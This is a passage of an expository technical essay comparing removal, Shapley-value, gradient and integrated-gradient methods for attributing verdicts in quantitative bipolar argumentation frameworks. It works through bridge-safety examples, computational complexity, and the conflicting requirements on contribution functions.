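The formula goes through every set of arguments that could have arrived before x. For n arguments besides the topic, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such sets, and *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* counts two calculations of the topic's strength for each. Storing the verdict for every set saves some work, because 2ⁿ verdicts are enough to calculate the Shapley values of all n arguments. At a million verdicts a second, twenty arguments take about a second, forty take almost two weeks, and sixty take more than 36,000 years.

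We can often shrink the problem. An argument with no path to the topic never changes the verdict, so its value is 0 and leaving it out doesn't change the other arguments' values. If only twenty of forty arguments can reach the topic, the calculation takes a second again. The graph's shape can also reduce the number of verdicts to compute. A single line of twenty arguments has over a million subsets but only 21 different verdicts, because arguments beyond the first gap are cut off from the topic. Grouping arguments reduces the number of sets. If four speakers made the forty arguments and each speaker counts as one player, there are only 16 sets, but the result is one number per speaker.

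There is probably no fast exact method that works for all graphs. There appears to be no published complexity result for Shapley values in QBAFs, but there are several for closely related problems. These results use #P, a class of counting problems such as counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. *The Complexity of the Shapley Value for Regular Path Queries* (2022) treats the links of a graph as players and gives a group value if its links form a suitable path between two given points. Computing the links' Shapley values is at least as hard as every problem in #P once paths can have three or more links, even in graphs that consist of successive levels. *Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2024) also proves an intractability result for games about reaching one point from another.

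A similar result is easy to prove for DF-QuAD, using graphs in which a middle layer of arguments supports the topic and an outer layer supports some of the middle arguments. The topic and the middle arguments have base scores of 0, and the outer arguments have base scores of 1. The topic's final score is 1 if the graph contains an outer argument and a middle argument it supports, and 0 otherwise. Shapley values for such graphs encode how many sets of arguments contain no such pair, and counting those sets is a standard #P-complete problem. One can solve for the count after computing the Shapley values for a series of slightly different graphs. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) describes this as the technique behind most hardness proofs for Shapley values and uses it for a game based on the knapsack problem.

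Replacing the graded verdict with a yes-or-no one doesn't make the Shapley value easier to compute. Suppose a claim has only direct attackers, and we ask which of them brought its strength below 0.2 under quadratic energy. The claim falls below 0.2 once the sum of the attackers' strengths exceeds a threshold, so this is a weighted voting game, in which a group wins if its members' weights reach a quota. *Shapley Meets Shapley* (2013) notes that in such games even checking whether a player's Shapley value differs from zero is NP-complete.

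The practical alternative is to sample orders at random, record each argument's effect on arrival and take the average. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. Because each effect lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, guarantees that about 74,000 orders bring the estimate for one argument within 0.01 of the true value with 95 per cent probability, however many arguments there are. With forty arguments, this takes about three million verdicts instead of a trillion. Far fewer orders are often enough, because most effects vary less than the bound allows for. For the sensor log, whose effect is either 0 or −0.125, about 150 orders are enough.

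A sampling error of 0.01 is harmless for a contribution of −0.3 but can reverse the sign of a small one, such as the first actor's 0.004. Sampled values always add up exactly to the change in the verdict, because the effects do so in every order, so we can't use a correct total to judge whether the sample was large enough.

### Debates that nobody could have held

In machine learning, Shapley values are a popular way to explain a model's predictions, with the input features as the players. They have drawn much criticism there, and some of it also applies when the players are arguments.

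One complaint about Shapley values is that they credit features that don't matter. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares them with abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. The Shapley calculation also includes sets that don't guarantee the prediction, so a feature can get a non-zero value without belonging to any abductive explanation.

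The Shapley value can give an argument a share of a change even when removing that argument would leave the verdict the same. Suppose a report of strength 1 and a rumour of strength 0.3 both attack the claim that a bridge is safe, which starts at 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the report alone lowers the claim to 0, and adding the rumour changes nothing. The rumour still gets a share of −0.075, and the report gets −0.425, because in one of the two orders the rumour comes first and lowers the claim to 0.35. I don't think this counts against the Shapley value as a way of dividing up a change, since the rumour would have lowered the claim by itself, but it does count against reading the rumour's share as a reason why the claim ended at 0.

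A more general objection is that the average includes situations that never occur. A machine learning model usually needs a value for every feature, so the "absent" features take values from elsewhere, such as other records in the data. This can produce a house with ten bedrooms and a floor area of 30 square metres. The training data contained nothing like it, so the model's output may be meaningless, but that output still enters the attribution.

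QBAFs avoid the worst of this problem because a deleted argument needs no filler and every part of an acyclic graph has a well-defined verdict. But some of the partial debates still make no sense. In half of the orders for the bridge example, the sensor log is added before the crack report it supports. The log gets no credit in those orders, which is why its share is so small.

Two replies from machine learning keep the Shapley value but change what goes into the average. In 2020, Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which use only orders that fit the known causal structure, such as those in which causes come before their effects. The same year, Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed causal Shapley values, which let the features outside a group respond to those inside it, as they would if somebody intervened in the real world. Their nearest equivalent for arguments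 is probably the zero-score version of absence, in which the report still responds to the log.

Neither reply comes with a ready-made translation to QBAFs, and for the bridge the possible combinations give very different results:

| Orders | Meaning of "absent" | Crack report | Sensor log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Deleted | −0.3125 | −0.0625 |
| Both | Base score 0 | −0.1875 | −0.1875 |
| Report first | Either | −0.25 | −0.125 |
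| Log first | Deleted | −0.375 | 0 |
| Log first | Base score 0 | −0.125 | −0.25 |

Every row adds up to −0.375. Under "causes before effects", the log would come first, since influence runs from the log to the report to the claim. In the order of a debate, the report would come before the log, because people can only support a report that somebody has already made.

For debates, the second ordering seems more natural to me. It removes the absurd cases and gives the same result for both meanings of "absent". The values match those of intrinsic removal, which also counted the report first but without a stated reason. However, this ordering violates the axiom that players who make the same difference must get the same value. Ordering the two inspectors' reports by date gives the earlier one −0.5 and the later one 0, just because one inspector was quicker. It would be better to fix the order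 only where one argument replies to another. Neither inspector was replying to the other, so both orders stay in the average and each report keeps its −0.25.

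## What does the gradient of a verdict measure?

The gradient needs no deletions and no partial debates. Kampik and colleagues write the gradient-based contribution of an argument x to a topic argument a as

Ctrbₐ(x) = ∂σ(a) / ∂τ(x)

This is a partial derivative, the topic's change per unit of change in x's base score when that change is very small.

In the bridge example, DF-QuAD gives the claim that the bridge is safe a strength of σ(a) = τ(a) · (1 − τ(b)) · (1 − τ(c)). The derivative of this strength with respect to the crack report's base score, τ(b), is −τ(a) · (1 − τ(c)). With respect to the sensor log's base score, τ(c), it is −τ(a) · (1 − τ(b)). With all base scores at 0.5, both derivatives equal −0.25, so raising either τ(b) or τ(c) by 0.01 lowers the claim's strength by 0.0025.

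The two engineers, who would give the log base scores of 0.55 and 0.45, needed this number. The claim ends at 0.1125 for one of them and 0.1375 for the other, so a disagreement of 0.1 about the log shrinks to 0.025 in the verdict. The claim, which is the topic, has a gradient too. It is +0.25, so if the committee trusted the bridge a little more at the outset, only a quarter of that extra trust would appear in the result.

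Gradients are rates, so they need not sum to the change in the verdict. Here they sum to −0.5, while the claim fell by 0.375. Multiplying each rate by the argument's base score gives −0.125 each, or −0.25 in total, which doesn't match the fall either.

### One sweep back through the graph

The chain rule of calculus avoids the need to write out the whole formula, which soon becomes unwieldy. If a small change in c changes b at one rate, and a change in b changes a at another, then a changes with c at the product of the two rates.

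We first compute all the final strengths as usual. Then we start at the topic with a rate of 1 and work backwards. At each link, we multiply the rate by how strongly the argument at the link's head responds to the argument at its tail. If several links lead from an argument towards the topic, we add the rates they give. Finally, we multiply each argument's rate by a factor that converts it from a rate for the argument's final strength into a rate for its base score.

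Under DF-QuAD, the factor for an attack is −s times the product of (1 − strength) over the target's other attackers, where s is the target's base score τ if its attackers outweigh its supporters and 1 − τ if its supporters outweigh its attackers. The factor for a support is s times the same product taken over the target's other supporters. The last factor is 1 − |E|, where E is the argument's own aggregate.

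In the bridge example, the attack on the claim has a factor of −0.5. The report's aggregate is 0.5, so its last factor is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. For the log, we multiply −0.5 by the factor for its support of the report, which is 0.5. Nothing attacks or supports the log, so its last factor is 1 and its gradient is also −0.25.

Yin, Potyka and Toni developed this method for DF-QuAD in a 2023 conference paper, *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*. They point out that the sweep is the procedure used to train neural networks, and they prove that it takes time proportional to the number of arguments, though strictly the number of links matters as well. With forty arguments besides the topic, one forward pass and one backward pass give every gradient, whereas removing each argument in turn requires computing 41 verdicts and exact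 Shapley values require about a trillion.

### Why the report and the log get the same score

Removal attributed three times as much to the report as to the log, and the Shapley value attributed five times as much. Both methods delete the report in some of their comparisons, which also disconnects the log from the claim. Changing the report's base score leaves the log connected. The gradient depends only on how the scores enter the formula, and the two scores enter it in the same way.

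The two gradients are equal only because the two base scores are equal. If the report's score were 0.9, its gradient would still be −0.25, but the log's gradient would shrink to −0.05, since further support adds little to a report that people already believe. So an argument's gradient can depend more on other arguments' scores than on its own.

The tie also depends on the semantics. Under quadratic energy, the report's gradient is about −0.26 and the log's about −0.10. The flattening curve reduces the effect of a change in the log's score twice, once at the report and once at the claim.

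### One path or several

Yin and colleagues sort arguments by the paths that lead from them to the topic. An argument with no path is disconnected. One whose only path is a single link has a direct influence, and one whose only path runs through other arguments has an indirect influence. They call an argument with several paths "multifold connected".

When only one path connects an argument to the claim, the argument's gradient is negative or 0 if the path contains an odd number of attacks, and positive or 0 if it contains an even number. The log's gradient is negative because its path contains one support and one attack.

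They then claim several properties for DF-QuAD. The gradient always exists, and it is 0 for a disconnected argument. For an argument with a single path, the gradient is the same whatever the argument's base score, and multiplying it by the base score gives exactly the effect of setting that score to 0, a property they call completeness. Completeness implies that arguments with equal products have equal effects and that a larger product means a larger effect.

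They also claim counterfactuality, but they test it by setting the argument's base score to 0, whereas Kampik and colleagues delete the argument. For the crack report, the base score times the gradient is −0.125. This matches the effect of setting the score to 0 but is a third of the effect of deleting the report.

Most of this fails when an argument affects the topic through several paths. In one of their counterexamples, an argument supports two others that both support the topic, and all base scores are 0.5. The gradient predicts that setting the first argument's score to 0 would lower the topic's score by 0.0625, but it falls by 0.09375. In another, an argument with a base score of 0.6 raises the topic's score from 0.1 to 0.316, yet its gradient is −0.18. The argument strengthens both the topic's supporters and the topic's attackers. Raising the argument's base score helps the supporters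 more up to 0.5 and the attackers more beyond that, so lowering it slightly from 0.6 would raise the topic's score. Yin and colleagues call this behaviour "a feature, not a bug", since the effect does change direction. That is a fair defence of the gradient as a rate of change, but a reader who takes the minus sign to mean that the argument lowered the topic's score will be wrong.

### Tweets and a film

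The first of their two case studies concerns a tweet claiming that up to 20 people were being held hostage in a Sydney café. Earlier work on fake news had turned the tweet and seven replies into a graph. All base scores are 0.5, and the tweet's final score is 0.594. Because this exceeds 0.5, the tweet counts as true.

| Reply | Place in the graph | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| "yeah terrible" | Supports the tweet | +0.375 |
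| "pretty sure it was" | Supports the tweet | +0.125 |
| "this number is ridiculous" | Attacks "all reports say 13" | +0.0625 |
| "not convincing at all" | Attacks "this number is ridiculous" | −0.0625 |
| "you are an insensitive idiot!" | Attacks "this number is ridiculous" | −0.0625 |
| "nonsense" | Attacks "pretty sure it was" | −0.125 |
| "all reports say 13" | Attacks the tweet | −0.4375 |

The ranking makes sense as an account of the calculation. It also shows that the calculation uses little information about the tweets. The insult and the objection get the same number because they have the same base score and the same target.

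In the second case study, a film rating, the arguments have different base scores, which changes how we should read the gradients. The complaint about the writing has the largest gradient in magnitude, −0.21, compared with +0.176 for the praise of the acting. Yin and colleagues conclude that the writing has the highest negative influence on the film. But the complaint's base score is only 0.02, and setting it to 0 would raise the rating by 0.004, whereas setting the praise's base score of 0.16 to 0 would lower the rating by 0.028. The rating is most sensitive to the complaint about the writing, even though that complaint contributes the least to it. The gradient is therefore useful for deciding which base score to measure more carefully, but not for explaining why the film got 0.85.

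In *Applying Attribution Explanations in Truth-Discovery Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024) have since applied attribution scores to another kind of graph, which is used to judge claims together with their sources.

### Saturation

The gradient fails on the two inspectors' reports, each with a strength of 1, for the same reason that removal did. Under DF-QuAD, a small change in one report's strength has no effect on the claim while the other report is at full strength, so both gradients are 0. Under quadratic energy, each report's gradient is −0.08. These add up to −0.16, although the claim's strength fell by 0.4.

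The gradient can also be zero for an argument that nothing duplicates. Suppose the sensor log in the original example had a base score of 1. It would raise the crack report to full strength regardless of the inspector's credibility, and the claim would fall to 0. The report's gradient would then be 0, even though it is the only argument that attacks the claim. Removal would detect the report's effect, because deleting it would bring the claim back to 0.5. The zero gradient correctly indicates that the inspector's credibility no longer matters, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude that the report doesn't matter.

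A third example suggests that this is more than a curiosity. *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks (Technical Report)*, the longer version of Yin, Potyka and Toni (2023), presents a graph of 48 arguments about whether to investigate an online transaction for fraud. All of them have base scores of 0.5. The case for investigating has a final strength of 0.254, so no investigation starts. The argument that the transaction is a fraud case supports investigating, and the argument that it is not attacks investigating. The supporting argument has a gradient of +0.499.

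The published scores imply that the attacking argument has a final strength of about 0.992. Deleting it would raise the case for investigating from 0.254 to 0.75 and reverse the decision. Yet by the paper's formula its gradient is only about −0.008, about one-sixtieth the size of the losing argument's, because it has so much support that its own base score hardly matters.

Yin and colleagues explain the low verdict by noting that the negative gradients, though fewer, are larger on average than the positive ones. The figures appear to contradict this. They say that no other negative gradient is larger than this one, so the negative gradients average at most 0.008 in size, while the +0.499 alone puts the average of the 29 positive gradients above 0.017. Even if the negative gradients were larger on average, that couldn't explain why the verdict is low, because gradients measure how fast the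 verdict changes, not its level.

### The kink

Strength in DF-QuAD changes without jumps, but its slope can change suddenly. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.8, with one attacker and one supporter, both with a strength of 0.5. The two sides cancel and the claim stays at 0.8. If the attacker's strength rises by 0.01, the claim falls by 0.008, but if it drops by 0.01, the claim rises by only 0.002. The slope is −0.8 in one direction and −0.2 in the other, so the derivative does not exist at this point.

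An argument's strength changes with the aggregate at a rate of τ, its base score, when its attackers outweigh its supporters, and at a rate of 1 − τ when its supporters outweigh its attackers. The two rates are equal only if τ is 0.5. The difference is easy to miss because many examples in the literature set every base score to 0.5.

Kampik and colleagues state that DF-QuAD's linear adjustment is differentiable, but their own formula for it has a kink where the two sides balance exactly and τ is not 0.5. They prove that the gradient satisfies local faithfulness, which requires a contribution to match the effect of a small change in the base score, but the proof applies to differentiable semantics. For DF-QuAD, the result therefore needs an exception at the kink. They also describe as differentiable a rule that counts only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter, although this rule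 has a kink whenever two attackers tie for strongest.

Yin and colleagues also argue that the gradient always exists because DF-QuAD is made up of differentiable functions. When attack and support balance exactly, their formula assigns −τ to an attacker and 1 − τ to a supporter (times the usual factors), which are the slopes for *raising* a base score. This convention is usable, but it gives the wrong slope for lowering an attacker's base score.

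Exact balance may be rare when the scores are finely graded, but the kink also makes the gradient misleading near balance. If the supporter has a strength of 0.51 instead of 0.5, the attacker's gradient is well defined at −0.2, which implies that raising the attacker's score by 0.1 would lower the claim's strength by 0.02. The actual drop would be 0.074, because the attacker overtakes the supporter almost immediately.

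The kink also undermines the claim that the gradient is constant along a single path. The film in the second case study has a base score of 0.79, and the points in its favour have a joint force of about 0.295. The gradient for the complaint about the writing is −0.21 when the complaint's base score is below 0.295 and −0.79 when it is above. If that base score is 0.5, completeness implies that setting it to 0 would raise the rating by 0.395, but the actual increase is only 0.224. The proof doesn't account for cases where the argument's own base score determines which side is stronger. The gradient's sign is more reliable, since both slopes are negative and any nonzero gradient has the right sign.

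Quadratic energy avoids the kink because its curve is flat around zero, but this flatness also gives every direct attacker and supporter in an evenly balanced debate a gradient of 0. If a claim, its one attacker and its one supporter all have base scores of 0.5, deleting the attacker would raise the claim's strength to 0.6, even though the attacker's gradient is 0.

### Integrated gradients

Neural networks saturate too, and in 2017 Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed a fix called integrated gradients. The method starts from a baseline, a set of scores that represents "no input". It moves all the scores in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values and averages the gradient for each score along the way. An argument's contribution is its average gradient times the change in its score. The contributions add up to the total change in the verdict because they sum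 all the small changes along the path.

For the bridge, suppose the base scores of the report and the log rise together from 0 to 0.5, while the claim's base score stays at 0.5. The report's gradient weakens steadily from −0.5 to −0.25, so its average is −0.375. Multiplying this average by the 0.5 rise in the report's base score gives the report an attribution of −0.1875. The log gets the same, and the two sum to −0.375, which is the change in the claim's score. For the two inspectors, each report's gradient goes from −0.5 to 0 as both scores rise from 0 to 1, so each report gets −0.25 instead of the 0 given by the gradient at the final scores.

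The value −0.1875 is also the Shapley value found earlier for the case where an "absent" argument stays in the graph with a base score of 0. The two values match because both methods split the overlap between the two pieces of evidence equally. Under DF-QuAD, the methods agree exactly whenever each argument has only one path to the topic and, across the debates they compare, the stronger side never switches between attack and support for any argument. In such graphs, a hundred sweeps would closely approximate a Shapley value that otherwise takes a great deal of computation.

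The method has the same weakness as this Shapley value, because choosing a baseline also requires deciding what it means for an argument to be absent. A crack report that nobody believes gets 0 here too, because its score equals the baseline.

No published work appears to apply integrated gradients to QBAFs. They are not among the four functions that Kampik and colleagues compare, and Yin and colleagues' 2026 paper on contrastive explanations builds on removal, plain gradients and Shapley values. Anyone applying integrated gradients to DF-QuAD must first deal with the kink. A path that only crosses the kink causes no problem, because a single point doesn't affect an average. But in the earlier example, the claim at 0.8 has an attacker and a supporter that both have a score of 0.5. If both rise together from 0, they balance at every step, so the whole path runs along the kink. With the slopes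 that Yin and colleagues' formula assigns there, the attacker would get −0.4 and the supporter +0.1, a total of −0.3, even though the claim's score stays at 0.8.

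## Can one attribution method satisfy every reasonable requirement?

In the bridge example, the crack report's contribution is −0.375 by removal, −0.3125 by the Shapley value and −0.25 by the gradient. One way to choose between such methods is to list the requirements any attribution should meet and check which methods meet them. Kampik and colleagues did this for their four contribution functions and found that none meets every requirement. Some of the requirements contradict each other, so no method can meet them all.

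### The requirements

Let σ₋ₓ(a) be the topic's final strength without argument x, as before, and let σ[x+δ](a) be the topic's final strength after x's base score changes by δ. Three of the four main requirements have both a basic form, which concerns only whether a contribution is positive, negative or zero, and a stricter quantitative form.

| Requirement | Basic form | Quantitative form |
|---|---|---|
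| Directionality | Ctrbₐ(x) = 0 if no path leads from x to a | None |
| Contribution existence | If σ(a) ≠ τ(a), then Ctrbₐ(x) ≠ 0 for at least one x other than a | The contributions of all arguments other than a sum to σ(a) − τ(a) |
| Counterfactuality | Ctrbₐ(x) has the same sign as σ(a) − σ₋ₓ(a), or is 0 if that difference is 0 | Ctrbₐ(x) = σ(a) − σ₋ₓ(a) |
| Local faithfulness | If Ctrbₐ(x) is positive, a slightly higher τ(x) raises σ(a) and a slightly lower one reduces it; if Ctrbₐ(x) is negative, the reverse | σ[x+δ](a) = σ(a) + δ · Ctrbₐ(x), up to an error that shrinks faster than δ |

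Counterfactuality applies only to arguments other than the topic. The 2024 paper left this restriction out, and *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* adds it.

The basic form of local faithfulness places no condition on a contribution of 0. A function that assigns 0 to every argument therefore satisfies both this form and directionality, but it violates contribution existence whenever the topic's final score differs from its initial score.

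Kampik and colleagues also considered strong faithfulness, which extends local faithfulness to changes of any size. It allows an argument a contribution of 0 only if no change in its base score would affect the topic. None of the four functions satisfies strong faithfulness under any of the semantics they studied. They regard it as too strong a requirement for graphs in general, because raising an argument's base score can first lower the topic's strength and then raise it.

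### Which methods meet them

They tested the four functions under five semantics. Three of these are DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule. The fourth, squared DF-QuAD, combines strengths as DF-QuAD does but adjusts the base score along a curve that flattens out. The fifth, the Euler-based top rule, counts only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter. The published results are:

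| Requirement | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directionality | All five | All five | All five | All five |
| Contribution existence | Quadratic energy, Euler-based | Quadratic energy, Euler-based | All five | Quadratic energy, Euler-based |
| Contribution existence, quantitative | None | None | All five | None |
| Counterfactuality, both forms | All five | None | None | None |
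| Local faithfulness, both forms | None | None | None | All five |

The choice of semantics matters only for the basic form of contribution existence. Kampik and colleagues prove all the failures of that form with the case of the two inspectors, which causes the same problem under DF-QuAD, squared DF-QuAD and the Euler-based top rule.

The gradient's "all five" for local faithfulness does not hold at the kinks described earlier, where the derivative doesn't exist. Squared DF-QuAD has the same kink as DF-QuAD.

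Kampik and colleagues' published result that removal satisfies contribution existence under quadratic energy appears to be wrong. Their proof has a gap, as the following graph shows. An argument x (base score 0.6) attacks the topic (base score 0.5). Three other arguments, each with a base score of 0, also attack the topic. An argument z (base score 0.5) supports all three, and x attacks all three.

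While x is present, its attack outweighs z's support and the three stay at 0. The topic then faces an attack of 0.6 and falls to about 0.368. If we delete x, each of the three rises to 0.2, so the total attack is still 0.6 and the topic's score doesn't change. Deleting z or any of the three doesn't change it either. Every removal-based contribution is therefore 0, although the topic has lost 0.132.

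The proof assumes that some direct attacker or supporter with non-zero strength has no other path to the topic. On this graph, x is the topic's only attacker with non-zero strength, and it has three other paths to the topic. Intrinsic removal also gives only zeros on this graph. The result for the Euler-based rule still holds, because under that rule an argument with a base score of 0 stays at 0 whatever supports it.

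Philosophers call this kind of case preemption, in which a cause produces an effect and also disables the backups that would otherwise have produced it. x's contribution is exactly 0 only for well-chosen numbers, but it would stay close to 0 if those numbers changed slightly.

### Why no method can satisfy them all

Kampik and colleagues illustrate the conflict between counterfactuality and local faithfulness with a graph of five arguments. We can adapt it to the bridge:

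- a: The bridge is safe to keep open. (Base score 0.5)
- b: The deck's movement is normal. (Base score 0, supports a)
- c: The first girder alarm shows damage. (Base score 0, attacks a)
- d: The second girder alarm shows damage. (Base score 0, attacks a)
- e: The monitoring system works properly. (Base score 0.5, supports b, c and d)

Nobody believes b, c or d without the monitoring system, so under DF-QuAD each of the three ends up with a final strength of τ(e). Writing t for τ(e), the claim's aggregate is

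E = (1 − t)² − (1 − t) = −t(1 − t)

The aggregate is never positive, so the claim's final strength is

σ(a) = 0.5 − 0.5 · t(1 − t)

As trust in the system rises from 0 to 0.5, the claim falls from 0.5 to 0.375, because the two alarms together outweigh the one reassuring reading. As trust rises further, the claim recovers, because under DF-QuAD a second attacker adds less and less as the first approaches full strength. The contributions of e depend on how much we trust the system:

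| τ(e) | σ(a) | Removal | Shapley value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42 | −0.08 | −0.043 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 | −0.083 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.395 | −0.105 | −0.093 | +0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.083 | +0.5 |

In the row for 0.7, deleting e would raise the claim from 0.395 to 0.5, so counterfactuality requires a negative contribution. But a small increase in e's base score also raises the claim, so local faithfulness rules out a negative contribution. No attribution method can satisfy both requirements in this case.

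The two requirements already conflict when e's base score is 0.5. Counterfactuality again requires a negative number, but the claim is at its lowest there, so changing e's base score in either direction raises the claim. Local faithfulness therefore allows only 0. In the row for 1, the Shapley value violates counterfactuality as well, because it gives e a negative contribution although deleting e would change nothing.

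Any function that satisfies counterfactuality gives each argument the same sign as removal does, and the basic form of local faithfulness depends only on these signs. So on any graph where removal violates this form of local faithfulness, every other function that satisfies counterfactuality violates it too. Kampik and colleagues found such a graph for each of the five semantics.

Under quadratic energy, an argument can lower the topic's strength overall and still have a positive gradient. Suppose the topic has a base score of 0.5 and is attacked by an argument x with a base score of 0.4. x also supports two arguments with base scores of 0, both of which support the topic. The topic's final strength is about 0.492, and deleting x would return it to 0.5. Yet x's gradient is about +0.023, because a small increase in x from 0.4 would raise the topic more through the two supporters than it would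 lower it through the direct attack.

In this example, a small increase in any of the three arguments' scores would raise the topic's strength, but the topic's strength has fallen. A locally faithful function can't give any of the three a negative contribution, so its contributions can't add up to the fall. Local faithfulness therefore also conflicts with the quantitative form of contribution existence, even if local faithfulness requires only that contributions have the right signs.

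The quantitative forms conflict even on the original chain of claim, crack report and sensor log. Only removal satisfies quantitative counterfactuality, since the property is defined by the removal formula, and only the gradient satisfies quantitative local faithfulness. On the chain, the two methods give different values for both arguments. Neither method's contributions sum to the fall in the claim's score, so neither satisfies quantitative contribution existence. Exact figures for deletion, sensitivity and shares therefore require three separate numbers per argument.

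### When the signs agree

These conflicts don't arise in every debate. In the film example, each argument gets the same sign from all four of Kampik and colleagues' functions, although the functions rank the arguments differently.

Attribution methods cannot give an argument opposite signs if every argument has only one path to the topic, as in a debate where each argument replies to exactly one other. The number of attacks on the path then determines the direction of the argument's influence. Deleting the argument, adding it to a partial debate or changing its base score can only show an influence in that direction or none.

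An argument with several paths to the topic can still have a fixed direction if the number of attacks is even on all of them or odd on all of them. Kampik and colleagues speculate that such arguments never push the topic in the opposite direction. This is true for all five semantics, because a stronger supporter never lowers an argument's strength and a stronger attacker never raises it. The monitoring system does not meet this condition, because one of its paths contains no attack and the other two contain one each.

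Even when there is only one path, one requirement can call for a contribution of zero and another for a non-zero contribution. In the earlier case where the sensor log has a base score of 1, counterfactuality requires the crack report's contribution to be negative, but local faithfulness requires it to be 0.

If an argument has both a helpful and a harmful path to the topic, it is worth calculating its removal-based contribution and its gradient before describing it as for or against the claim.

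### Were the requirements designed to fit the methods?

Removal is the only one of the four functions that satisfies counterfactuality, the Shapley value is the only one whose contributions always sum to the change, and the gradient is the only one that satisfies local faithfulness. But quantitative counterfactuality restates the definition of removal, and quantitative local faithfulness restates the definition of a derivative, so satisfying these principles is not a point in favor of either method.

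Kampik and colleagues show some awareness of this problem. Intrinsic removal has no requirement of its own in their table, and they say they could easily adapt counterfactuality to fit it. They call this "arguably pointless" because the new requirement would exist only for intrinsic removal to satisfy. But the same objection applies to the quantitative forms that removal and the gradient satisfy.

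The requirement that contributions sum to the change is less circular. It comes from the efficiency axiom in game theory, and it rules out removal and the gradient as ways of dividing up a verdict. But it doesn't single out the Shapley value. In the bridge example, the Shapley value with absent arguments set to a base score of 0 also satisfies it, as does counting the report before the log. A function that gave the whole change to one arbitrarily chosen attacker would satisfy it too.

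The objection therefore rules out ranking the methods by how many of the table's requirements each one meets. The failures in the table are still informative, because no definition guaranteed them. For example, it isn't obvious in advance that an argument's Shapley value can have the opposite sign from its contribution as measured by deleting it, but Kampik and colleagues found this under all five semantics. In their DF-QuAD example, an argument has a Shapley value of +0.002 although deleting it would raise the topic's strength by 0.011.

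They present the analysis as a way to choose a function for a particular use, which seems the right way to read it. Yin and colleagues don't name a single best function either in their 2026 paper on contrastive explanations.

### Do nearer arguments count for more?

A fairer test might use a requirement that wasn't derived from any of the methods. Kampik and colleagues tried one such requirement, which they call proximity. An argument y is strictly closer to the topic than x if every path from x to the topic goes through y. In that case, proximity requires y's contribution to be at least as large as x's, ignoring signs.

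A strong rebuttal is enough to violate this requirement, which sounds plausible because x can affect the topic only through y. Suppose the crack report has a base score of 1, and a re-examination of the girder with a base score of 0.9 attacks the report. Under DF-QuAD, the report's score falls to 0.1 and the claim that the bridge is safe ends at 0.45. Deleting the report would raise the claim's score by 0.05, whereas deleting the re-examination, the more distant argument, would lower it by 0.45, which is nine times as much.

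Removal, intrinsic removal and the Shapley value violate proximity under all five semantics. The gradient violates it under four, and Kampik and colleagues did not settle whether it also does under the fifth, the Euler-based top rule. For the Shapley value, their counterexamples need larger graphs and the violations are small. Under DF-QuAD, for instance, the nearer argument gets 0.0037 and the more distant one 0.0057.

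They dropped proximity from their main list because they couldn't find a function that satisfied it, which gives some force to the objection that the requirements were tailored to the methods. But the fault here seems to lie with proximity, because an account of the girder debate should treat the re-examination as more important than the report it nearly defeated.

They conjecture that the Shapley value satisfies proximity if every path from x to the topic consists only of supports. The conjecture is true. If a group of arguments contains neither x nor y, adding x doesn't change the topic's strength, because x can't reach the topic without y. Adding y either raises the topic's strength or leaves it unchanged, because y's paths to the topic also consist only of supports. The Shapley value of y minus that of x is a weighted average, over all such groups, of the effect of adding y minus the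 effect of adding x, so y's value is at least as large as x's. Neither value can be negative, so the same holds for their absolute values.

Their second conjecture, that the gradient satisfies strong faithfulness in graphs where no argument's influence ever changes direction, is false. A counterexample is the evenly balanced debate described earlier, in which a claim, its one attacker and its one supporter all have base scores of 0.5. The attacker's gradient is 0 under quadratic energy, so strong faithfulness would require that no change in the attacker's base score affect the claim. But raising that score to 1 lowers the claim's strength to 0.4.

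Similar examples exist for three of the other semantics. One that works for both DF-QuAD and squared DF-QuAD is a topic with a base score of 0, an attacker of strength 0.8 and a supporter of strength 0.5. The supporter's gradient is 0 because the topic can't fall below 0, yet raising the supporter to 1 would raise the topic. Under the Euler-based top rule, a supporter that isn't the strongest has a gradient of 0 until it overtakes the strongest. These examples don't show whether the same can happen under the ordinary Euler-based rule.

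Part of the conjecture still holds. If an argument's influence never changes direction and its gradient is not 0, the sign of the gradient matches the direction of the effect for a change of any size.

### Graphs that contain only attacks

Al Anaissy and colleagues carried out a similar analysis for graphs with attacks but no supports or base scores. Every argument effectively starts at 1, and under most of the rules they consider, attacks can only lower its strength. One rule, the h-categoriser, sets an argument's strength to 1 / (1 + the sum of its attackers' strengths). The max-based rule replaces the sum with the strength of the strongest attacker, and the card-based rule gives priority to the number of attackers over their strength. The counting semantics counts attackers and defenders along all paths, giving less weight to longer paths.

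They test two impact measures. The first is the revised version of Delobelle and Villata's measure, which removes the attacks on an argument before deleting it. The second uses the Shapley value, but differently from Kampik and colleagues. This measure first divides each argument's loss of strength among the attacks on that argument. To find the impact of a more distant argument, it multiplies the shares along each path to the target, makes the product positive if the path has an even number of attacks and negative if odd, and sums over the paths.

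Suppose c attacks b and b attacks a. Under the h-categoriser, c has a strength of 1, b of 0.5 and a of about 0.667. The attack on a lowers its strength by 0.333, and the attack on b lowers b's by 0.5. So b's impact on a is −0.333, and c's is 0.5 × 0.333, or about +0.167. These impacts sum to −0.167, although a lost 0.333. If the players are whole arguments, as in Kampik and colleagues' version, b gets −0.417 and c gets +0.083, which sum to a's actual change of −0.333. Using Shapley values therefore doesn't guarantee that an attribution adds up to the change in the verdict.

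Their version requires less computation because the only players in each calculation are the attacks on one argument. If a graph has forty arguments and none has more than five attackers, their version considers at most 32 sets of attacks for each argument, or 1,280 in total. The other version considers about a trillion sets.

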